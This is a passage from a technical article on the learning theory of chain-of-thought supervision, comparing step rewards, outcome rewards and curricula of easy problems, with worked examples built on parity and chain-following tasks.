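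This difference in feedback changes the order of learning. With step rewards, every level receives useful feedback even while the levels below it are still random. Lyu and colleagues prove that a single policy-gradient update can then teach the whole chain, if the update credits each step only with its own reward and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With imitation, the labels for a level become useful only once the level below is correct. The model then learns one level per update, so 32 relevant bits again take 5 updates. Here the proof needs neither the extra strings nor the filter.

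Learning speed depends on whether each step gets feedback that fits the inputs it actually received, not on whether the method is reinforcement learning. Imitation with teacher forcing also learns all levels at once, while step rewards that compare each step with the fixed label teach them in order.

Lyu and colleagues also consider rewarding only the final answer. The expected reward is the correlation between the correct answer and the model's average final output, the same quantity that made answer-only training fail. For parity on uniformly random inputs, the policy gradient is therefore almost identical for all target subsets. The lower bound from the previous section extends to outcome rewards in this setting, even though the model writes a full chain on every attempt.

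### Who knows the right steps

To write the labels for the 64-bit problem, a teacher must already know which 32 positions count, and so must whoever computes the step rewards. The universality theorems similarly require labels for the output of every gate. Someone who can list those outputs has a program for the function, and may have little use for a network that imitates it. The theorems are more relevant to tasks such as mathematical word problems, which people can work through step by step without being able to write the program. But people skip steps, and none of these proofs shows that the steps in a typical written solution are small enough for a model to learn. Malach acknowledges that suitable chains may be expensive or even impossible to obtain.

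Correct labels can still be useless. Suppose a teacher in the 64-bit problem gives only two sub-results, each the parity of 16 of the relevant bits. Both are steps toward the answer, but a learner would have to find each group of 16 among 4.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities, so the problem is nearly as hard as it was without the labels.

Giving a model room to write doesn't help by itself either. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) studies transformers trained from scratch with a scratchpad, a space for intermediate text. It measures a task's difficulty by its globality degree, roughly the number of input tokens that must be considered together to get any information about the answer. The running example has a globality degree of 32, while each label in the tree requires only two entries. If the training data don't specify what belongs in the scratchpad, the task is still hard to learn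 for the same reason. Supervising the scratchpad's content can break the task into parts with a low globality degree.

### Mistakes at test time

Even a model that has learned every step well will sometimes make a mistake, and later steps build on that mistake. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse how such errors grow. One of their examples computes 7 × 26 through the sub-questions 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If a model answers 15 to the first sub-question and makes no other mistake, the error grows from 1 to 10 and the final answer is 192.

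They split the final error into two parts. One is the error that the model would make on the last sub-question if all earlier steps were correct. The other comes from arriving at a different last sub-question because of earlier mistakes. To bound the second part, let φ be the most that the model's answer can change when a question changes by one unit, and let δ be the corresponding limit for how strongly each new question depends on the earlier questions and answers. If φ ≥ 1 or δ ≤ 1, the bound for a chain of K steps is proportional to

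1 + r + r² + … + r<sup>K−2</sup>, with r = φδ.

For 31 steps, this factor is 9.6 when r is 0.9, 30 when r is 1, and 164 when r is 1.1. As the chain gets longer, the factor stays bounded in the first case, grows linearly in the second and grows exponentially in the third. If δ is above 1, growth can be exponential even when the product of φ and δ is below 1, because a new question may depend directly on an earlier question. Zhang and colleagues also show that their bound is the best possible. When the model, the loss or the rule that generates the questions lacks such a stability limit, a model that is arbitrarily close to correct on every question can still end with the largest possible error.

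The lemma of Wies and colleagues bounds the final error rate by the sum of the step error rates. It concerns how often steps are wrong, while Zhang and colleagues measure how far off they are, so the exponential growth in their result is consistent with the lemma. If a model gets nearly every step exactly right, as it can with bits, the risk of a wrong answer grows at most linearly with the length of the chain. The lemma gives no useful bound when every step is slightly off, as in a numerical calculation with rounding, because every step then counts as wrong. Discrete steps therefore have an advantage, although one wrong bit can reverse the answer.

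Zhang and colleagues assume that the rule for generating the sub-questions is given at test time, so their bounds don't cover a model that must also learn what to ask next. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) examines a model that learns the repeated step itself, using a simplified linear form of attention. There too, the test error can stay bounded, grow polynomially or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on the balance between the length of the training chains and the amount of context. The error grows exponentially when training on supervised steps teaches the model an incorrect step that enlarges existing errors each time the model repeats it.

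*Law And Order* (2026), an applied study of translating tax law into formal rules, found that errors were concentrated in the examples with the longest calculations, which fits this theory. This is only weak evidence that errors accumulate, since longer calculations may also contain harder steps. Repeatedly correcting the rules removed most of the errors. With GPT-6, accuracy on individual lines reached 100% on a separate test set.

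The lemma also requires the test problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* shows that a model trained on a fully supervised scratchpad can generalize poorly when the two distributions differ. As a remedy, it proposes an "inductive scratchpad", in which special tokens separate the states of a computation and the model learns a single rule that produces each state from the previous one. The model can then apply that rule more times than it did in any training example.

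## The case that outcome rewards need little more data than step rewards

Jia and colleagues prove that outcome rewards need at most polynomially more data than step rewards when coverage is good. They conclude from this that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the training algorithms, since outcome data contain enough information.

Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones. A single policy μ produced all the attempts, and each comes with its total reward R, between 0 and 1. The learner must use these records to choose a policy π with a high value J(π), the average total reward π would earn.

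### Filling in the missing step rewards

The method turns outcome data into step-reward data. It starts from a set of M candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of state and action. The learner then does the following:

1. It splits the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, it looks for the candidate r whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. This is a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum over all records of (r(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>) − R)².
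3. In the second half, it replaces each total with the step rewards from the fitted function r̂, and passes the completed records to any offline method that expects step rewards.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) had already used this regression in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, for a learner that collects its own data in a problem with a limited number of states. Each attempt gives one linear equation for the unknown step rewards. They proved that in this setting the learner's total loss compared with the best policy grows only as the square root of the number of attempts, so its average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

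Efroni and colleagues also point out that one can't in general reconstruct the step rewards from their sum. A problem with two steps shows why this need not matter. The learner chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the state before the second choice is "even" if the first choice was 0 and "odd" if it was 1. Here are two different reward functions for this problem:

| Actions | True step rewards | Alternative step rewards | Total |
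|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.9 |

The alternative reward function gives 0.3 less for the step into the odd state and 0.3 more for the step out of it. Every total stays the same, so no amount of outcome data can distinguish the two functions. But every policy has the same value under both, and an offline method that receives the wrong step rewards still finds the best policy, which is to choose 1 twice.

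The fitted numbers are therefore good enough for choosing a policy but can be misleading as scores for individual steps. For example, the fitted number for the first choice of 1 is 0.1, while the true number is 0.4.

### Two measures of coverage

The fitted totals have small errors on attempts like those in the data. But learning requires estimating the value of other policies, which produce different attempts. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the data cover what those policies do.

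One measure compares whole trajectories. The trajectory coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory τ under the new policy and its probability under the data policy:

C<sub>traj</sub>(π) = max over τ of P<sub>π</sub>(τ) / P<sub>μ</sub>(τ).

The state-action coverage coefficient makes the same comparison for one step at a time:

C<sub>sa</sub>(π) = max over h, s and a of P<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>h</sub> = s, a<sub>h</sub> = a) / P<sub>μ</sub>(s<sub>h</sub> = s, a<sub>h</sub> = a).

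For both coefficients, 1 is the best possible value and a large number means poor coverage.

Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between 0 and 1, and the state is the parity of all choices so far. The reward for each step is an unknown function of the step number, the current parity and the choice. Unlike in the 64-bit problem, the parity depends on every choice rather than a hidden subset, and the learner can see it. The data come from a policy that chooses at random.

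From the second step on, the random policy is equally likely to be in either state and to make either choice, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. No policy can reach a combination with probability above 1, so C<sub>sa</sub> is at most 4. But each sequence of 20 choices has probability 1/2<sup>20</sup> under the random policy. A deterministic policy produces one sequence every time, so its C<sub>traj</sub> is 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576.

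C<sub>sa</sub> is never larger than C<sub>traj</sub>, because the probability of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them. It is much smaller here because half a million trajectories share each state. If the state were the full list of past choices, as it is for a language model whose state is all the text so far, trajectories would never share a state after diverging, and C<sub>sa</sub> would also be 2<sup>20</sup>.

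With step rewards, it is easy to see why the smaller coefficient is enough. The learner can make the error at each state and action small on average in the data, and a new policy can raise the average squared error at any step by a factor of at most C<sub>sa</sub>. With outcome rewards, only the error in the total is small. The obvious way to carry this over to a new policy is to reweight whole trajectories, and the weight is a product with one factor for each step:

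[π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) / μ(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>)] × … × [π(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>) / μ(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>)].

In the example, each factor is 2 along a deterministic policy's own path, so the product doubles with every additional step. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that methods that fit whole trajectories had received little attention because researchers feared this exponential growth.

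### The guarantee

Jia and colleagues prove that outcome data need only the smaller coefficient. With n recorded attempts, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every policy π:

|J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H<sup>3/2</sup> · √(C<sub>sa</sub>(π) · log(M/δ) / n),

where J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) is the value of π according to the fitted step rewards and c is a constant. To estimate the value of a policy to within ε, it is therefore enough to have a number of attempts proportional to

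H³ · C<sub>sa</sub>(π) · log(M/δ) / ε².

If the coverage and the set of candidate reward functions stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data. The amount of data depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so the learner can consider a very large number of them.

Learning from step rewards also depends on coverage. Suppose the data policy takes some action in only one attempt out of 100. A learner needs on the order of 1/ε² trials of that action to tell whether it is better than another by ε, so it needs about 100/ε² attempts, whether or not the records include step rewards.

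When the learner uses the fitted rewards to choose a policy, it tends to pick one whose value they overestimate. This could be any policy it is allowed to consider, so the guarantee for the final policy depends on the worst C<sub>sa</sub> among all of them. In the 20-step example this makes no difference, since the coefficient is at most 4 for every policy. When some policies have poor coverage, Jia and colleagues use pessimism, a standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning. The learner keeps all models of the problem that fit the data well, finds each policy's lowest value under these models, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. The data then need to cover only the best policy.

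### Why cancelling errors do little harm

The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. Let f(s, a) be the fitted reward minus the true reward for a state and action. A good fit makes the sum of these errors small for attempts in the data, but individual errors can still be large if positive and negative ones offset each other. A new policy might combine the same steps so that the errors add up instead.

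The Markov property prevents this, because it means that the future of an attempt depends on the current state and not on how the attempt got there. For example, half of the random attempts pass through the state "odd after ten choices". Let X be the sum of the errors in the first ten steps and Y the sum in the last ten. Suppose that X is +0.1 for some routes into this state and −0.1 for the others. For the total to cancel every time, Y would have to be −0.1 after the first kind of route and +0.1 after the second. But the second half of an attempt can't depend on the route, so any continuation that follows one route also follows the other. Some attempts in the data would then have a total error of at least 0.1, and the fit would not be good.

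The same argument works when the errors are only approximately zero. Among attempts that pass through a given state s, the Markov property makes X and Y independent, so their variances add up:

Var(X + Y | s) = Var(X | s) + Var(Y | s).

If the total error hardly varies, neither the error accumulated before a well-visited state nor the error after it can vary much. Each such state s therefore has a number φ(s) that is close to the accumulated error on arrival, whatever the route, and the error from there to the end is close to −φ(s). In the two-step example, φ is −0.3 for the odd state and 0 for the even state.

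This determines the individual errors too. A step from state s to state s′ changes the accumulated error from φ(s) to φ(s′), so its own error must be close to φ(s′) − φ(s). Along any path, including one that never occurs in the data, the errors then add up to

[φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + [φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − φ(s<sub>2</sub>)] + … + [φ(end) − φ(s<sub>H</sub>)].

Everything cancels except φ(end) − φ(s<sub>1</sub>). The accumulated error is zero at the start, and at the end it is the small total error from the fit. So the new policy can combine the steps in any order without the errors adding up.

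The argument can fail at states that the data policy rarely visits, because large variations in the error there would hardly affect the fit. But a new policy visits such states at most C<sub>sa</sub> times as often as the data policy. The chance of reaching one during an attempt is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it grows at most linearly with H rather than exponentially.

Jia and colleagues call the result the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. If f(τ) is the total error over a trajectory, it states that

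E<sub>π</sub>[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C<sub>sa</sub>(π) · E<sub>μ</sub>[f(τ)²].

One factor of H comes from adding up the chances of meeting a badly covered state. The other two come from the small errors left over at each step, which can add up to H times the size of a single error and are then squared in the formula.

The constant c in their proof is 7,425. For the 20-step example, this makes the factor in front of the data error about 240 million, which is much worse than the 2<sup>20</sup> (about 1 million) from trajectory coverage. The lemma gives the better bound only from 30 steps on.

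Yuan and colleagues later found a simpler proof of a sharper inequality with no hidden constant:

(E<sub>π</sub>[f(τ)])² ≤ (1 + χ²<sub>1</sub> + … + χ²<sub>H</sub>) · E<sub>μ</sub>[f(τ)²].

Here χ²<sub>h</sub> is the average probability ratio at step h under the new policy, minus 1. The inequality limits the average error instead of the average squared error, and a limit on the average error is enough for the value of a policy. The factor in brackets is at most H · C<sub>sa</sub>, which improves on the original lemma by a factor of H². For a deterministic policy in the 20-step example, χ² is 1 at the first step and 3 at each of the others, so the factor is 1 + 1 + 19 × 3 = 59.

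A sum can replace the product of 20 ratios because we can switch from the random policy to the new policy one step at a time, beginning with the first step. The average error under the new policy is the average under the random policy plus the 20 changes that the switches cause. We can compute each change from the random attempts alone, because the Markov property guarantees that whatever follows a given state and action in the data would also follow them under the new policy. The calculation gives each attempt a weight that depends only on its state and action at the step being switched.

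In the example, these weights are moderate. For each step after the first, an attempt has weight 2 if it matches both the state and the action of the new policy, −2 if it matches only the state, and 0 otherwise. Weights for different steps are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add rather than multiply. The initial average contributes 1, the first step 1, and each of the other 19 steps 2, for a total of 40. This is the example's factor, slightly better than the 59 from the general formula.

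### Sample sizes for the 20-step example

To turn these factors into numbers of attempts, suppose that each step reward is either 0 or 1/20. The first step has 2 combinations of state and action and each of the other 19 has 4, so there are 78 combinations and 2<sup>78</sup> candidate reward functions. Jia and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the fit is at most 16 · log(2M/δ) / n. The table shows how many attempts then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every policy's estimated value is within 0.1 of the truth. The second row repeats the calculation for 100 steps with rewards of 0 or 1/100.

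| Steps | Possible trajectories | Attempts, using Yuan and colleagues' inequality | Attempts, using trajectory coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 million | 5.5 million | 97 billion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 134 million | 5.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> |

Even the better guarantee has no practical value at 20 steps, because it requires more attempts than there are distinct trajectories. At 100 steps it requires attempts equal to only a tiny fraction of the trajectories, while the bound based on trajectory coverage is far too large to be useful.

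This example needs far fewer attempts because the totals are exact and each one gives a linear equation in the step rewards. There are 78 unknown step rewards, but at each of the 38 later states (two parities at 19 steps), reward can move from the steps before to the steps after without changing any total, as in the two-step example. That leaves 40 quantities to determine. About 50 random attempts will almost always determine them, and with them the value of every policy. With step rewards, about 20 random attempts are usually enough to see all 78. Learning from totals therefore takes two or three times as much data in this small problem. The general bounds are meant for problems with too many states to list, where the learner must rely on a set of candidate functions.

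### Comparisons instead of scores

Sometimes nobody gives an attempt a score, but a person can say which of two attempts is better. Jia and colleagues extend their result to such preference data. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that τ wins against τ′ is

e<sup>r(τ)</sup> / (e<sup>r(τ)</sup> + e<sup>r(τ′)</sup>),

where r(τ) is the total reward of τ. Instead of using least squares, the learner picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Comparisons reveal only differences between totals, but this is enough, since adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which policy is best.

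The proof joins each pair of attempts into a single attempt of 2H steps and negates the errors of the second. The total error of this longer attempt is the error in the difference between the two attempts' totals, so the lemma applies and the guarantee again depends on C<sub>sa</sub>.

The range of the rewards now matters much more. If totals can be as large as V, the error bound contains the factor V · e<sup>2V</sup>, and the number of comparisons needed contains the square of that factor. Raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the number by about 220 million. It grows this fast because the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain when the difference in totals is large. An option with a lead of 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell these leads apart. Jia and colleagues think this exponential growth comes from the Bradley–Terry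 model itself, so a better analysis would not remove it.

The extension also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward function. Earlier analyses of DPO relied on trajectory coverage. The new bound uses C<sub>sa</sub> instead, but it requires that each state and action lead to one fixed next state and that the trained policy not make any trajectory too much more or less probable than the original policy does. The second requirement still constrains whole trajectories, even though C<sub>sa</sub> does not.

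### What the theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues assume that one fixed policy collected the data in advance, and they leave to future work the case where the learner collects its own data. They also assume that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one. If it doesn't, the fitted totals can be wrong even with unlimited data.

These results do not cover computing time. In the 20-step example, the least-squares fit is an ordinary linear regression, which a computer solves immediately. For a general set of candidates, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best one, even if that requires trying them all.

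The recorded total must also be exact. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) drop this requirement and assume only that the recorded total is right on average. With step rewards between 0 and 1, an attempt whose 20 step rewards add up to 12 might be recorded as 20 with probability 60% and as 0 otherwise. Their algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to H<sup>4</sup> · C<sub>sa</sub> / ε², up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth with H and ε in general.

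For step rewards, the corresponding lower bound is proportional to H³/ε². Ren and Xie conclude that learning without step scores takes H times as much data, or 20 times as much for 20 steps. The difference can be larger for a particular problem. Their hardest case is a chain with a single state at each step and two possible actions. With step rewards, a learner could judge the actions at each step separately and would need only about H²/ε² attempts, so outcome rewards increase the data needed by a factor of H², or 400 for 20 steps. This factor is still polynomial in H, as Jia and colleagues argue it must be.

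The most consequential assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie show that the result fails if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right. Suppose each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong action, and the data come from random choices. Only about one attempt in a million succeeds, so a typical dataset contains only failures, and a learner can infer almost nothing from it about which actions are right. Their bound implies that no method can be sure to come within 1/8 of the best success rate with fewer than about 262,000 attempts, even though C<sub>sa</sub> is only 2. The bound doubles with each additional step. With step rewards, a learner could identify the right action at every step from a single attempt.

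One could turn this outcome into a sum by recording in the state whether any mistake has occurred and giving the whole reward at the last step. But random attempts almost never reach the last step without a mistake, so C<sub>sa</sub> would then be 2<sup>20</sup>. The amount of data needed would still be exponential, because of poor coverage rather than the form of the outcome.

Learning can still be feasible when the outcome isn't a sum of step rewards. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that collects its own data and gets only a "good" or "bad" label at the end of each attempt. If the labels follow a parametric model (a formula with a limited number of unknown parameters), the paper's algorithm learns efficiently in both data and computing time.

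Ren and Xie also prove a polynomial guarantee for some outcomes that aren't sums. Among other conditions, any two candidate reward functions with different step rewards must also produce clearly different outcomes in the data. This is stricter than what the theorem for sums requires. The two reward functions in the two-step example would violate this condition because their totals are identical, although that kind of ambiguity is harmless for sums.

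## When final-answer rewards alone can teach the steps

If a model starts the 64-bit problem with no information about which 32 positions count, outcome rewards provide almost none. The third view concerns more favourable conditions, in which the base model (the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts) already gets the steps partly right and the training data include easy problems.

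### How a final score affects a single step

An illustrative calculation for the 64-bit problem shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model already writes out the tree of 31 sub-results, and each one is the correct parity of its two inputs with probability p, independently of the others. Mistakes cancel in pairs, so the answer is right when their number is even. The probability of this is

(1 + (2p − 1)<sup>31</sup>) / 2.

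The answer is right 50.05% of the time at p = 0.9, which is hardly better than guessing, and 76.7% of the time at p = 0.99.

If one step becomes slightly more accurate while the other 30 stay the same, the chance of a right answer rises by (2p − 1)<sup>30</sup> times that improvement. This factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.9 and 0.55 at p = 0.99. It also equals the difference in success rate between attempts with this step right and attempts with it wrong. That difference exceeds the sampling error after about 60 attempts at p = 0.99, but only after about 1.8 million at p = 0.9.

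Versions of the problem with fewer relevant bits have fewer steps, and the rate is much higher:

| Bits that count | Steps | Rate at p = 0.6 | Rate at p = 0.9 | Rate at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.00006 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 15 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.044 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 31 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.0012 | 0.55 |

A model with p = 0.9 learns almost nothing from the 32-bit version but a lot from the 4-bit version. If it uses the same skill for both, practice on the 4-bit version raises p until the 32-bit version provides a strong signal too. But at p = 0.5 the rate is zero in every row, so the model needs some initial competence to learn even from the 4-bit version.

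Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, measure the effect of one step on the outcome with the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | the model makes this choice) / P(success | it makes another choice).

For a correct step in the 64-bit calculation, ρ is 1.0025 at p = 0.9 and 3.4 at p = 0.99.

Their analysis treats a language model as choosing, at each step, from a fixed set of skills that it already has. Each skill turns the text so far into one next token. Training changes only how likely the model is to use each skill at each step, and it uses only successful attempts. The expected change in the model's score for a choice A is then proportional to

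P(A | success) · (1 − P(A)) · (1 − 1/ρ).

The score rises if ρ is above 1 and falls if ρ is below 1. The formula simplifies to P(A | success) − P(A), so a choice's score changes by its frequency among successful attempts minus its frequency among all attempts. At p = 0.9, a given step of the 64-bit problem is right in 90% of all attempts and 90.02% of successful ones. In the 4-bit version, it is right in 97.6% of successful attempts.

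The ratio can be far closer to 1 when the model has not yet learned which bits count. Barzilai and colleagues analyse a model that goes through d bits in order and either includes each bit in the parity or skips it, at first with equal probability. One wrong choice makes the answer correct only half the time, so a right choice helps only if all the others are right too. The ratio is 1 + 1/2<sup>d−1</sup>, which for 64 bits exceeds 1 by about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

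Learning is much easier when partly correct attempts have a better chance of success than bad ones. Suppose that each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ. The ratio for every correct step is then 1/λ, however long the chain is. With λ = 0.5, each correct step doubles the chance of success. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct chain in this case. If the ratio for correct steps is always at least 1 + α, the number of updates for a chain of S steps is at most proportional to

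S² · (1 + 1/α) · log(S/m) / m²,

where m is the smaller of the permitted failure rate and the lowest initial probability of a correct choice at any step. A chain twice as long therefore needs about four times as many updates.

But this formula doesn't count failed attempts. The procedure samples until an attempt succeeds, and successes can be rare at first. If the base model makes the right choice half the time and λ is 0.5, about one in 7,500 attempts succeeds when there are 31 steps, and about one in 3 trillion when there are 100. So unless the model can begin with shorter problems, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with length, even though the number of updates does not.

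### Easy problems in the training data

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that easy problems can determine whether learning is feasible. In their task, the input lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, then gives a starting point on one of the chains. The model must name the last point of that chain. For example, if the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4 and the starting point is 7, the answer is 5, and the direct solution is to write 1 and then 5.

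The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward of 1 if this is the correct end. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for all n if it has to answer immediately or may write only a fixed number of steps. A single-layer transformer can solve it if it may write as many steps as it needs.

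A problem's difficulty depends on how far its starting point is from the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the s-simplicity mass of a dataset as the share of its problems that start at most s steps from the end. If every starting point is equally likely and n is 101, the 5-simplicity mass is 5%.

The theorems concern a one-layer transformer with linear attention. The base model is slightly more likely, by some fixed margin, to take a correct step forward along the chain than a step backward, and it has some chance of switching to the other chain. Training then follows the exact gradient of the expected reward.

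Suppose first that a fixed share c of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step the model writes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for all starting points, including any harder than the training problems. Getting a whole chain of n steps right requires ε to be smaller than about 1/n, so the training time grows as n⁴, which is still polynomial.

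Now suppose that every training problem starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. Then the model hardly changes for an exponentially long time. Its probabilities for whole attempts stay within ε of the base model's until time ε²e<sup>κn</sup>, where κ is a positive constant.

The difference comes from what Ran-Milo and colleagues call long jumps, steps that change the distance to the end by two or more. A long jump is equally likely to land on either chain, so after one, the model reaches the correct end half the time, whatever it did before. If each step has a 10% chance of being a long jump, a model that needs 3 steps avoids them with probability 73%, and its reward then depends on whether it moved in the right direction. A model that needs 100 steps avoids them with probability 0.003%, so its success rate is almost exactly one half, and a small change in its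 behaviour has almost no effect on that rate.

The positive theorem also requires the training problems to be either very easy or very hard, with none in between. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of the proof. They trained small transformers on problems of all difficulties, starting from tiny random weights instead of a base model with a forward preference. With chains of 12 points, these transformers solved 99.3% of the test problems. In another run, all the training problems started at most 4 steps from the end, and the trained model solved every test problem, at distances of up to 11 steps.

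The researchers also ran two experiments with more realistic models. Each problem consists of equations that define variables in terms of one another, such as a = 3, b = a + 4 and c = a + b, and the model must find the value of one variable. The reward depends only on the final answer and on whether the response has the required format. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. The second used a model with 100 million parameters that had learned from worked solutions to problems with up to 10 operations.

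| Training problems | Qwen, tested on difficulty 15 | Small model, tested on difficulty 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test difficulty | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Mixed, up to the test difficulty | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Mixed, without the hardest levels | 91.6% | 78.7% |

The small model got 128 tries per problem and was counted as solving it if any try was correct. In the last row, the highest difficulty in training was 10 for Qwen and 17 for the small model. Both models did much better on hard problems after training on easier ones than after training on the hard problems alone. "Easy" is relative to the base model. The small model's mixtures started at difficulty 10, the upper limit of its pretraining data.

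Mixed data are also more varied, which alone might have improved accuracy. But when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, including easy problems still improved accuracy substantially. The run on hard problems alone had stopped improving, so it wasn't too short. They describe its result as a complete failure to generalize. For Qwen, however, an accuracy of 52.9% matches the theorem's prediction only if the model could already solve about half of these problems before training.

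Ran-Milo and colleagues list several limitations. The theorems cover only one artificial task and one very simple type of transformer, with exact gradients and convenient starting weights. The negative theorem applies only to training data from the family of distributions they study. The experiments with language models cover one kind of mathematical problem and one training setup, so they are evidence that the mechanism is relevant to such models but don't show how general it is.

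They also found that Qwen fails on the hard problems if it trains only on very easy ones, so problems of intermediate difficulty may matter.

### From short problems to long ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large the gaps between difficulty levels can be. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning outcome rewards that a program can check. In the paper's task, the model gets a starting state and a list of L transitions, and must work out the final state. The experiments, for example, use 96 states arranged in a circle, and each transition moves a certain number of places around it.

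The model can already carry out a single transition almost perfectly, but it still has to learn which transition in the list to use at each step. At first, it attends equally to all of them.

Let d be the number of states, and let Δ be the probability that the model writes the correct next state, minus the probability that it writes any one unrelated state. Huang and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct final answer is approximately

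1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δ<sup>L</sup>.

With d = 2, L = 31 and Δ = 2p − 1, this is the formula from the 64-bit calculation, although the paper's proof requires a large number of states. The gradient is proportional to Δ<sup>L</sup>(1 − Δ). The factor Δ<sup>L</sup> makes the gradient tiny for long problems when Δ is well below 1, and the factor 1 − Δ shrinks it toward zero once the model has mastered a problem.

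If all training problems have the same length L, outcome rewards work only up to a certain length. When L is below a threshold C, the model learns the task in polynomial time. When L is above 2C, the model starts out no better than guessing, and the gradient is exponentially small in L. Step labels with teacher forcing remove this barrier.

Training on problems of mixed lengths can also overcome the barrier, even without ordering them by difficulty. The model learns the short problems first, which concentrates its attention on the correct transitions in longer problems too. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. How fast it works depends on R, the ratio between one length in the mixture and the next.

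In a mixture of 5-step and 15-step problems, the shorter problems have fewer wrong transitions competing for attention, so when the correct transition gets 50% of the attention in the 15-step problems, it gets about 78% in the 5-step ones. The model still makes some mistakes on the short problems, so they provide a useful gradient while the long ones start to contribute. If the longer problems have 500 steps instead, the correct transition gets 50% of the attention in them only after it gets 99% in the 5-step problems. By then the model makes almost no mistakes on the short problems, their gradient has nearly vanished, and progress is very slow.

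In the theorems, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is proportional to d<sup>C−1</sup> when the ratios are very large, and at most proportional to d<sup>CR/(C+R)−1</sup> when the ratio is moderate, up to factors common to both cases. For C = 10 and R = 2, the exponent falls from 9 to 0.67. After the wait, the model masters the new length quickly in both cases. Very large ratios therefore cause long plateaus followed by sudden jumps, but the total time remains polynomial in d.

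Experiments with the 96-state task fit this account. When all training problems had the same length, the model learned the 5-step task but made almost no progress with 15 or 45 steps. When it trained on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems, it learned one length after another. When the mixture had only 5- and 35-step problems, its reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero.

Huang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, with a reward for the exact product. The 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The 4-billion-parameter model learned from 4-, 5- or 6-digit numbers alone, so a stronger base model can begin with harder problems.

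When the mixture of number lengths had small gaps between them, the models learned to multiply progressively longer numbers. With large gaps, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers in the mixture stayed at zero. For the larger model, one mixture ends at 10 digits and the other at 18, so their longest problems also differ in difficulty. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, where both mixtures end at 9 digits, but one includes every length from 3 to 9 and the other only 3, 6 and 9.

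In this theory, hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems can also be hard because they need rare skills or come from an unfamiliar context. Easy problems can't teach a skill that none of them uses, no matter how many a model trains on. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search.

### Where the first competence comes from

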